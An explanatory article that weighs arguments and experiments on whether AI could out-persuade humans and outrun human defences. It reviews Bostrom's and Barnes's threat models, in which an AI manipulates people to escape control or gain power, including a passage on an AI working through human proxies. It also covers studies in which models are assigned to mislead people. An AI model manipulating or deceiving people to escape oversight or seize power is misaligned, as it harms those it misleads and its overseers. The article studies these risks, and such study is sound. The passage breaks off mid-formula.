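# Arguments that AI could become superhuman at persuasion and outrun human defences

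## The claim, its history and its premises

Superhuman persuasion by AI became a public topic on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post with a count of 3.7 million views. Altman gave no definition, evidence or date. His sentence has become the usual shorthand for a longer argument that the best human persuaders are far from the limit of what is possible, that AI can persuade people in ways that humans cannot, that it will acquire the skill early, and that human defences will improve too slowly to contain it.

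Early reactions showed how vague the word "superhuman" was. About a week after the post, Lee (2023) gathered several for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, expected AI to become very good at working out what content to show people, how often and at what time of day, much as digital advertising already does, but he dismissed the idea of a hidden message that turns people into zombies. Aiden Buzzetti, who heads a political group, thought a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human. Phil Siegel, the founder of a disaster-preparedness centre, thought some AI technology had already reached the point Altman described. The three seem to have had different things in mind, and it is not obvious that they disagreed about any fact.

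The arguments mostly concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage in a fitting style. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, so that its replies serve a chosen goal. In a common form of post-training, people or other programs score the model's replies, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The goal is usually helpfulness, but a developer could just as well reward replies that change readers' minds. A user can also steer a finished model without training it, by writing instructions in ordinary language (a prompt).

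### From Bostrom to the first experiments

The idea is much older than ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it an influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. One is social manipulation, and the others are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. In *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Katja Grace writes that an AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants.

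Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could out-talk any single politician would not qualify on that ground alone. In his scenario, the AI becomes the main force in its own improvement and perhaps gains whichever superpowers it still lacks in the process. He does not have persuasion arrive earlier than the others.

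In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay that draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes considered whether persuasive AI could arrive well before AI that plans and acts strategically over long periods. She saw some reasons to think it could. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, feedback on whether it worked is plentiful, and skilled humans provide examples to imitate. Planning over months or years has none of these advantages.

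Barnes also proposed a test for highly competent persuasion. A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie to them and can fake videos, and they can talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is an even chance that, for the next few days, they trust it above their other sources of information. She gave a 15 per cent chance that, with roughly $100 million of dedicated effort, this would become technically possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning. She gave 30 per cent to each of two milder possibilities: a companion with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant whose advice people prefer to their friends' on questions they cannot check. Barnes called the figures "very made-up". She rated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the more standard worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did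 not intend. She worried more about the cumulative effect of persuasion than about any single act. Persuasive AI could help ideologies keep their followers and be passed on unchanged, and their truth would then matter less to which of them spread.

In 2025, experiments led to claims that AI had reached the threshold. In May of that year, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed an item "Superpersuasion is here" in *Import AI 414*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The item described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered people's quiz answers more effectively than human participants who were paid a bonus for doing the same. Clark used the word again in June 2026, in *Import AI 462*, for a comparison of AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Both comparisons set a standard far below Bostrom's, and neither study ran Barnes's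 test of lasting trust.

Other writers have moved away from the contest between rival persuaders, as Altman himself did in October 2025. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he tells the economist Tyler Cowen that he worries about a model that talks to the whole world, learns from it continually, and subtly convinces people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also rejects the picture of a salesman with a pitch. It argues that trusting a capable AI would usually be in a person's interest, which makes it hard to notice when it is not. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues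 that events had borne Altman out, mainly because users have become emotionally attached to chatbots and less because of the chatbots' skill in argument.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In most of this research, persuasion has a broad meaning: trying to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, for example by exploiting guilt or loneliness. Deception is trying to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false.

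Rational persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap. A fundraiser who accurately explains what a ten-pound donation will buy is using rational persuasion. If she makes the listener so ashamed that he pays to end the conversation, she is manipulating him, even if everything she says is true. If she invents a deadline, she is deceiving him. It is harder to classify what she is doing if she mentions only the one project out of five that succeeded. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, uses this kind of selective use of facts to show why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. People and AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion are likely to mix the two, so the review follows the wider literature in using "persuasion" for both.

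Persuasion is harder to judge morally when it serves good ends. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, whom the University of Birmingham page quotes, gives the example of persuading people to drop bad habits or eat better. Deception is also hard to attribute to a language model, because the ordinary definition refers to what the deceiver believes, and it is contentious whether a language model believes anything. Experimenters can avoid that question by checking whether a persuader's claims are accurate, or by assigning the persuader a false answer to defend, as the researchers did in the quiz study that Clark described.

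### How an experiment measures persuasion

The key measure is the persuasive effect, the change in attitude or behaviour that a persuasion attempt causes compared with a control group. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy stance on three scales from 0 to 100, and averaged the answers. Software randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Participants did not learn which kind of partner they had. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards all participants answered the same questions again.

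The neutral chat is there because ratings move for reasons that have nothing to do with persuasion. People reconsider a question on seeing it twice, or use the scale a little differently. Random assignment means that the groups differ at the outset only by chance, so any systematic difference at the end comes from the conversations. In its simplest form the calculation is

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

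If both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp), not 12, because the control group also rose by 2. Hackenburg and colleagues apply the same principle using a statistical model that also accounts for each person's first rating, the issue, and differences among individual persuaders and participants.

With an effect of 10 percentage points, everyone may have shifted slightly or a few people a great deal, so it does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. To show that AI persuades better than humans, an experiment must also measure the human persuaders' effect against the same control. The difference between the two effects is the AI's advantage. How much that difference means depends on who the humans were and how hard they tried, which is why researchers pay them for success.

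Studies can measure outcomes other than ratings. The quiz study measured participants' answers and paid a bonus for accuracy, so following a bad argument cost them money. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving participants a £1 bonus and recording what share they gave to charity. Researchers can repeat their questions months later to see whether an effect has lasted.

### The argument in five premises

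None of the writers above lays out the whole argument as a single chain. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Headroom exists. There is a wide gap between what the best human persuaders achieve and the most that any persuader could achieve.
2. AI has the means to use that headroom. The usual candidates are adaptive dialogue, which answers each doubt as it comes up; variant testing, which tries many versions of a message on an audience and keeps those that work best; and models of individuals, which fit the message to one person.
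3. AI will do so early, before it is superhuman at general intelligence.
4. Success in tests carries over to the world, where people vote, spend money and make decisions for institutions.
5. Defences improve more slowly than persuasion does, so that AI outruns them. To outrun defences is to improve so much faster than they do that a stated measure of harm, such as money lost to fraud, keeps rising despite them.

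The five premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about 33 per cent. But the premises play different roles in the argument, and if one is false, some reason for concern usually remains.

Without headroom, AI could equal the best human persuaders but not surpass them, and no one would need to fear messages more forceful than any people have met before. Scale could still matter, because a persuader only as good as a charismatic friend would be new if it were available to everyone at any hour. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes observes that hours of personal conversation are scarce in existing persuasion, and that AI could have a very large influence on opinion without being superhuman if people spend enough time with it.

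Headroom might also exist without AI being able to exploit it. AI's record would then level off near the human one. A partial failure is easier to imagine. AI might gain from the speed of its dialogue but learn little from testing variants of a message or from what it knows about individuals. Its skill would then be limited to what speed alone can deliver, and a rule that slowed it down might remove most of its advantage.

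If superhuman persuasion came late, it would arrive alongside AI that also plans and invents better than people do. Barnes thought that attention should then go to such a system's pursuit of power in general, with manipulation as one of several tools. Altman's ordering would be wrong, and the argument would again become part of Bostrom's. Societies would have some extra years to prepare, but they would have to defend themselves against a more capable system.

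If test results do not carry over, even experiments in which AI beats every human opponent are weak evidence about elections or markets. AI might be superhuman in a study, where participants have agreed to read and answer their partner's messages, but quite ordinary with voters, who can close the window. Experiments could also understate AI's persuasiveness, since a single conversation with a stranger is a poor stand-in for a companion that someone talks to every day for a year.

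The last premise is that defences will not keep up. If they did, the harm would not grow, even if all the other premises held and AI out-persuaded everyone on every task. Defences could keep up without people becoming harder to fool, because they also include software that filters manipulative content, proof that one is talking to a human, and legal limits on what developers may deploy. Hackenburg and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safeguards can keep pace. Their experiments were not designed to answer it, because they measured how persuasive AI was against human persuaders at one moment, and the premise is about how fast AI persuasion and defences improve.

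## What counts as superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than a particular group of humans on a particular task, channel and outcome, and a claim of it needs to specify all four. Clark introduced the June 2026 expert comparison with the words "AI can decisively out-persuade humans". This is a fair headline, but one of the results behind it is much narrower. In text conversations lasting about 14 minutes, AI moved the stated policy views of paid British volunteers 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, when views were measured immediately afterwards.

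### Six things to state

To make a complete claim that an AI is superhuman at persuasion, a person has to specify which humans it is compared with, which channel it uses, what outcome counts and how long that outcome must last. They also have to specify how resistant the targets are, what the targets stand to lose, and whether the measure is the effect of each contact or total influence.

AI's measured lead can nearly double depending on which people it is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues found a lead of 8.2 points over randomly chosen crowd workers, 5.6 over the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.6 over the debaters. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. All their human persuaders also worked alone, whereas a political campaign is a team that includes pollsters, researchers and writers, so outperforming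 its members individually would not show that AI can outperform the campaign.

The debater experiment might have turned out differently in speech or face to face. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. Each would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to several of that length without interrupting. Humans may also be more persuasive in person because of rapport and physical presence, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than similar messages in text.

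The outcome of persuasion might be a stated attitude, an action or a lasting conviction, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Someone can agree on a survey that sugary drinks should cost more and never sign a petition about it. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conviction is a stricter test still, since a convinced person keeps defending the view when friends attack it.

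Duration matters because most persuasion fades. When the researchers followed up with participants a median of ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Whether this counts as lasting superhuman persuasion depends on whether the term requires only that AI stay ahead of humans or also that its effect stay large.

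Disagreement is one kind of resistance, and AI did well against it. Among participants who began by opposing the policy they discussed, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But these participants had no special reason to hold out, did not know whether their partner was an AI, and lost nothing by changing an answer, so they were a different sort of target from someone guarding a password or their savings.

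Finally, a persuader can have a large effect on each person but reach few people, or have a small effect on each but reach many. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per viewing. Exposure may therefore matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

OpenAI has used the word "superhuman" for two very different levels of persuasive ability. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking catastrophic risks, came out two months after Altman's post and graded persuasion on four levels. A model at the medium level would be about as persuasive as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. At the high level it would match a "country-wide change agent". At the critical level, the only one OpenAI called a "superhuman persuasive threat", it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that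 goes against their natural interest.

A year later, OpenAI (2024) published a system card (a report on safety tests) for its o1 models. In a test of written arguments, the company defined "clear superhuman performance" as above the 95th percentile of human responses, and placed its models at roughly the 80th to 90th. By that standard, the top 5% of human responses would also be superhuman. OpenAI later stopped grading persuasion this way. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moves persuasion out of the framework and leaves it to rules on model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

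The table applies the six questions to the debater experiment, the test of lasting trust that Barnes proposed in 2021, and OpenAI's critical level.

| | Debater experiment | Barnes's test | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparator | Elite debaters | None | None |
| Channel | Text chat | Conversation, with fake video allowed | Any content a model can generate |
| Outcome | Stated policy view | Trust above other sources | Action against one's own interest |
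| Duration | Minutes, with a later follow-up | A few days | Not stated |
| Target | Paid volunteers with little to lose | Someone who knows the AI may lie | Almost anyone |
| Measure | Average effect per conversation | An even chance of success | Share of people moved |

Only the debater experiment compares AI with humans. Barnes's test and the critical level are absolute standards, so an AI that met either one would be superhuman only if no human could do the same.

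### Three versions of the claim

The claims that people make about superhuman persuasion fall roughly into three versions:

- The bounded version: AI persuades better than skilled humans at a bounded task.
- The broad version: AI persuades better than the best humans across most kinds of influence.
- The unlimited version: AI can move almost anyone to almost anything.

An experiment can settle the bounded version for only one task at a time, because AI could be superhuman at raising small donations and mediocre at selling houses. The result supports the claim for that task if AI has a larger effect than well-prepared professionals who are paid to win, with random assignment and a shared control group. AI has passed this test for changing policy views in text chat and for raising donations of up to £1. The result would count against the claim if a new group of experts, perhaps professional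 negotiators, matched the AI under the same conditions.

The broad version depends on how influence is divided into kinds. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) divides it into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. She reports that over time people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A questionnaire about policy after a single chat would not detect this, so a system could be far better than humans at keeping people coming back and still look ordinary in most persuasion experiments.

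The standard also depends on who "the best humans" are. A system that negotiated as well as a great diplomat and told jokes as well as a great comedian would have a wider range than any human in history, but it would not beat either specialist at their own trade. The broad version, as used here, requires AI to beat the specialists. Evidence for it would be AI outselling top salespeople with real customers, getting better terms than leading negotiators and building larger and more devoted followings than gifted organisers, all over a period of years. Evidence against it would be humans keeping their lead in several such fields where everyone was free to use the best AI and had good reason to. If firms kept paying star negotiators because they still got better deals, AI would not yet have met the standard.

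For the unlimited version, "almost anything" is as important as "almost anyone". The essay *Levels of superpersuasion* observes that an AI could surely persuade a person in five minutes that two plus two is four, but not to kill their own grandmother. A fair test would take randomly chosen people, warn them, and give them a strong reason to refuse. For example, researchers might promise each person a large sum for keeping a password secret for a week while the AI tried to get it. The results would support the unlimited version if nearly everyone gave up the password and also gave in to other requests they had strong reasons to refuse. They would count against it if a sizeable minority held out against the most capable systems, even after long contact. A single success would show very little, since some people give up passwords easily, and a failure by today's models would not rule out success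 by later ones.

### Tiers of persuasive ability

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, offers a ladder with four tiers, which he calls crude:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
3. Peak human ability, such as Bill Clinton's in face-to-face political discussion or Henry Kissinger's in diplomacy.
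4. Genuinely superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than peak human ability in several important dimensions.

Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. He accepts that AI beat professionals at narrow tasks in experiments, but his definition of persuasion is much wider. It includes deception, mass campaigns, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies or religions. He also gives the experiments less weight than AI's apparently small influence on the world so far. So one can accept the bounded version for text chat and still agree with him that AI has not reached the professional tier overall.

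His top tier is close to the broad version, and nothing on his ladder corresponds to the unlimited one. *Levels of superpersuasion* has more levels at the top. Above the ordinary human it places the charismatic leader, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause, and then an AI that is about as persuasive as such a leader but can work on a great many people at once, with a different appeal for each. The next level is a "truly hypnotic" persuader, which gets people to do some things they would never normally do by means that seem incomprehensible, and the last is complete control of behaviour. The essay says it would be surprising if anything above the AI that matches a charismatic leader were possible. That AI would have no more effect on each person than the most persuasive people in history had, so a ladder based on skill alone would miss the power it gets from reaching so many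 people.

### Whether a slight edge would be enough

People who fear that AI could seize power through persuasion often seem to assume that its persuasive ability would be unlimited. Others argue that being only slightly more persuasive than the best human would be enough.

The argument starts with human dictators, who gained enough power to make whole countries build weapons and factories for them. An AI could work through one human proxy, or fifty, instead of winning over a country in person, and put its effort behind whoever made progress. It could also succeed without convincing the average adult. If only one person in a thousand responded, an AI that approached a million people would still gain a thousand followers. It could wait years for a war or an economic crisis to make people more receptive. A few people also have much more influence than others, and an AI trusted by the head of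 a large technology company could reach an enormous public through that company's products.

A small advantage also matters when a contest is close or repeated many times. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of them.

Sceptics reply that people already compete fiercely for power. They notice when someone is gaining it and push back, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays open to attack until somebody fixes it. Persuasive AI also gives no advantage if rivals have AI that is equally persuasive. Luck matters too, because most would-be dictators fail, and those who succeed have often arrived at an unusually favourable moment. Backing many proxies would partly offset bad luck, but it would also be harder to hide than backing one.

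A more basic difficulty is that this plan requires strategy as well as persuasion, such as choosing proxies, waiting for a crisis and moving support from one person to another. If AI became superhuman at persuasion before it could plan over years, as Altman's ordering suggests, it could not carry out such a plan by itself, though humans could do the planning for it. The slight-edge argument is therefore more convincing about ambitious people who use AI than about an early AI acting alone. It is also quite convincing about ordinary close contests, such as elections, where a small advantage can decide the result.

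### Hard cases

A system that wins only because it types faster still meets the bounded version, because the other person's mind has changed just as much. This is close to what happened in the debater experiments, where an AI held to human speed and message length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Such a system isn't more skilled per word, so its lead may not carry over to settings where speed doesn't help. The lead also depends on what the human persuaders are allowed to do. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and did not let those persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A human team with a library of prepared answers might recover much of the lost speed, and nobody has yet shown that AI would beat such a team.

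A system that sends a million mediocre messages is harder to classify. Imagine a fundraiser who speaks to 40 people a day and persuades one in 20, gaining two donors. A program that writes to a million people and persuades one in 10,000 gains 100. It is 500 times less effective per contact but persuades 50 times as many people. Calling this superhuman persuasion would be misleading without adding "in total influence, compared with one person". Even its total influence may not be superhuman compared with an organised team, because political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle. The program mainly changes the cost of persuasion. OpenAI had this in mind in 2023 when it graded models by the quality of human persuasion they could reproduce for almost no money.

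Other systems might persuade paid volunteers but rarely get strangers to reply. If such a system shifts the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only one stranger in a hundred replies, the average shift among everyone it contacts is 0.1 points. A canvasser who shifts people by only 5 points, but gets one in five to stop and talk, averages a full point. The system is superhuman if the task starts once a conversation is under way, but the canvasser is ten times better if the task includes getting a stranger to talk. The broad version should include that step, because getting people's attention is itself a kind of influence.

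The last case is a mediocre arguer who is the target's trusted doctor. She may persuade a patient to start a difficult treatment with one plain sentence, when a champion debater the patient had never met would fail after an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuaders and participants who did not know each other, and they warn that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Evidence that an AI is more persuasive than any stranger would therefore not show that it is more persuasive than a person's doctor or sister.

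An AI could also take the doctor's place. If it earned a patient's trust over months of good advice, that would be a persuasive achievement and should count towards the broad version. But if a hospital installed it and told patients to follow its instructions, most of its influence would come from the hospital's authority, and a much less capable system might do almost as well. The patient would take the tablets in both cases, so a system can have a great deal of influence without being superhuman at persuasion in any of the three versions.

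## Experiments that set AI against skilled human persuaders

Experiments up to early 2025 did not settle whether language models persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 direct comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers divided each difference between model and human by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's responses vary. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

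The results behind the average vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the variation to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. When they analysed model, topic and format together, models seemed to do better in conversation than in single messages. But they were estimating five effects from 12 results, and they warn readers to be cautious. Another reason for caution is that one of the five estimates had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 being more persuasive than GPT-4, their more capable successor.

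The meta-analysis is also weak evidence about newer models or skilled people. Its search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, participants read one message and could not reply. Much of the early research also didn't compare AI with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that the studies in which models matched humans on political issues took their human messages from online crowd workers, whose writing can be poor.

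Live conversation produced results more favourable to AI. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4, when given personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the debates that were not ties. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the quiz study that Clark described, gave both parties a financial reason to try. It had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them chatted with a persuader, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time and with paid human persuaders 59.9 per cent. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7 per cent against 35.4. People who took the quiz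 alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, compared with 55.1 per cent for people answering questions on which Claude was misleading them.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but it lost about a point with each further question, while they did not decline. Part of the reason seems to be that people noticed Claude was misleading them. Some quiz takers remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and after this happened, compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not reliably ahead of humans overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from their first experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned between the two. The human persuaders in both comparisons had an incentive to win, but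 they were ordinary online participants who typed about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. In each Oxford-style debate, two sides argued for and against a motion, and five people rated them. Llama won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters tended to find it clearer, more confident and more formal than the humans, but no more convincing or original and no better at using evidence. These results put an older model level with good debaters, but far from consistently beating them.

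### Debaters, canvassers and laypeople

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested newer models against people chosen for their skill at persuasion and paid to persuade. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, which produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three concerned attitudes to 10 UK policies, and the fourth concerned donations to charity. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade mainly by providing information. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes earlier tests of 19 models on over 76,000 participants, which had led the researchers to expect this approach to work best for changing attitudes.

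The weakest human group was 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. To find better persuaders on the same site, the researchers ran a separate tournament with 1,154 people and four rounds over three weeks. They invited roughly the top tenth into the main experiment, and 87 took part. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

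For each conversation, the tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone half as effective as the AI would receive £7.50. They and the canvassers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The debaters had the most help. They voted on which policies everyone would discuss, knew them three weeks in advance, did an average of eight hours of paid research and held about five practice conversations.

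AI beat all four groups. The table shows each group's persuasive effect compared with the neutral chat and AI's lead over that group, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

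The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. AI led on all 10 policies, by between about 3 and 10 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants that the researchers examined. Its lead was about 9 points among people who were fairly unfavourable to the policy at the start and about 4 points among those who were fairly favourable. Neither AI nor a human can do much to raise the agreement of someone who already rates it at 85.

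An average can hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None had a larger effect than AI. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. People in the same group differed surprisingly little, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which would put nearly everyone within about 1.5 points of their group's average.

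If ordinary people differ so little, selection can't account for all of the tournament group's success. Even a tournament that perfectly identified the top tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 points, but the selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than the random ones. Better pay and more practice probably explain part of the difference. Motivation seems to matter, so experiments that pay human persuaders little may make AI look too strong by comparison.

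The estimates for individual persuaders are imprecise because persuaders averaged only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group. The statistical model deals with this by pulling each estimate towards the group average, which makes outliers harder to see. When the researchers removed that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every persuader were exactly as good as AI. It is therefore unlikely that the sample contained many exceptional persuaders whom the model missed. But it probably didn't include a one-in-10,000 persuader, and a short text chat may give such a person little chance to stand out.

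### Donations, and the effect months later

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

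Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers raised it by 6.6, or about 21p per person against 7p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The lead of 14.7 points is well established, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The three-to-one ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

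This is better evidence than a survey answer, since participants gave up real money, but it was only £1 that they had just received. AppcoUK's own donors had given an average of about £36 each, and a request of that size might require more trust than a ten-minute chat can build. Canvassers also normally work in person. The experiment shows that their experience does not transfer well to text chat, but not whether Claude would raise more than a canvasser on a doorstep.

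Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including helping people form a plan to give and explaining what their money would do. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, which would fit with Claude being rated higher on every item. The ratings may therefore not be a reliable guide to which techniques Claude used.

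In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views once more, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's remaining lead over the humans was small but unlikely to be due to chance. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

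The small effect that AI still had months later suggests that people in the original conversations had not merely been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. AI's effect also did not fade faster than the humans' did. AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans kept 5 per cent, although both figures are imprecise. AI's effect might have been expected to fade faster because people who receive a long message every few seconds have less opportunity to think of objections, and opinions formed with little thought tend to be less durable. The researchers registered their plans in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, which leaves somewhat more room for choices made after seeing the data.

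Still, a campaign that talked to each voter once, months before an election, would retain little of the effect the experiment measured on the day. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or build on it, or people might grow warier, as the quiz takers did with Claude. The follow-up does not show which is more likely, because nobody in these experiments talked to the same persuader week after week.

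### How far the setting favoured AI

Some features of the experiments gave AI an advantage it would not have in every setting. All the conversations were in text, so the canvassers could not use their voices, facial expressions or physical presence. The bans on pasting and on typing between turns also put the humans at a disadvantage.

Other features make it hard to know how the results would carry over to different people. Participants volunteered and received about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. AI was still ahead in first sessions, so familiarity with the task does not explain its lead, but people who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and little was at stake. The human persuaders did not include experienced salespeople or politicians, and a long career in sales may teach things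 about reluctant people that debating and charity work do not.

Each participant also heard from only one persuader, whereas a voter or a juror usually hears from both sides. An opponent could point out that half of the AI's claims were irrelevant, or that one of them was false. Llama faced such opponents in the Oxford-style debates and only broke even. But it was an older model than those in the later experiments, so it is impossible to tell how much the opposition mattered.

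Dropouts may also have biased the first two experiments. People who talked to a human were somewhat more likely to leave before giving a final rating, and those who stayed might have been unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and AI remained ahead. They have published their data and code but only 24 of the transcripts, partly because the rest often contain personal information. This makes it much harder for outsiders to check what the persuaders said than to check the statistics.

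### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

If AI's advantage came from techniques that people can copy, it might disappear once people had studied those techniques. People have improved at board games after exposure to machines that beat the best players. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had worked from, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person. They could also ask what the AI would have said in their place at any point in an old transcript.

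The coached debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the largest of any human group, but the estimated improvement of 1.0 points could be due to chance. AI's lead over the debaters fell only from 6.0 points to 4.1, even though the coaching had shown them what they were competing against. (These figures compare the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, so they differ slightly from those in the table.) Eight hours is a short course for people with an average of almost nine years' experience, and the result does not rule out larger gains from a year of practice.

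The researchers also tried bringing the AI's throughput, the amount of text it writes per unit of time, closer to that of the humans. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI had written 294 in under a second. In one version of the experiment, software delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds, and the researchers told the models to keep their messages short.

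The models didn't follow the length instruction exactly, so the researchers reset it each day using the formula

next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p),

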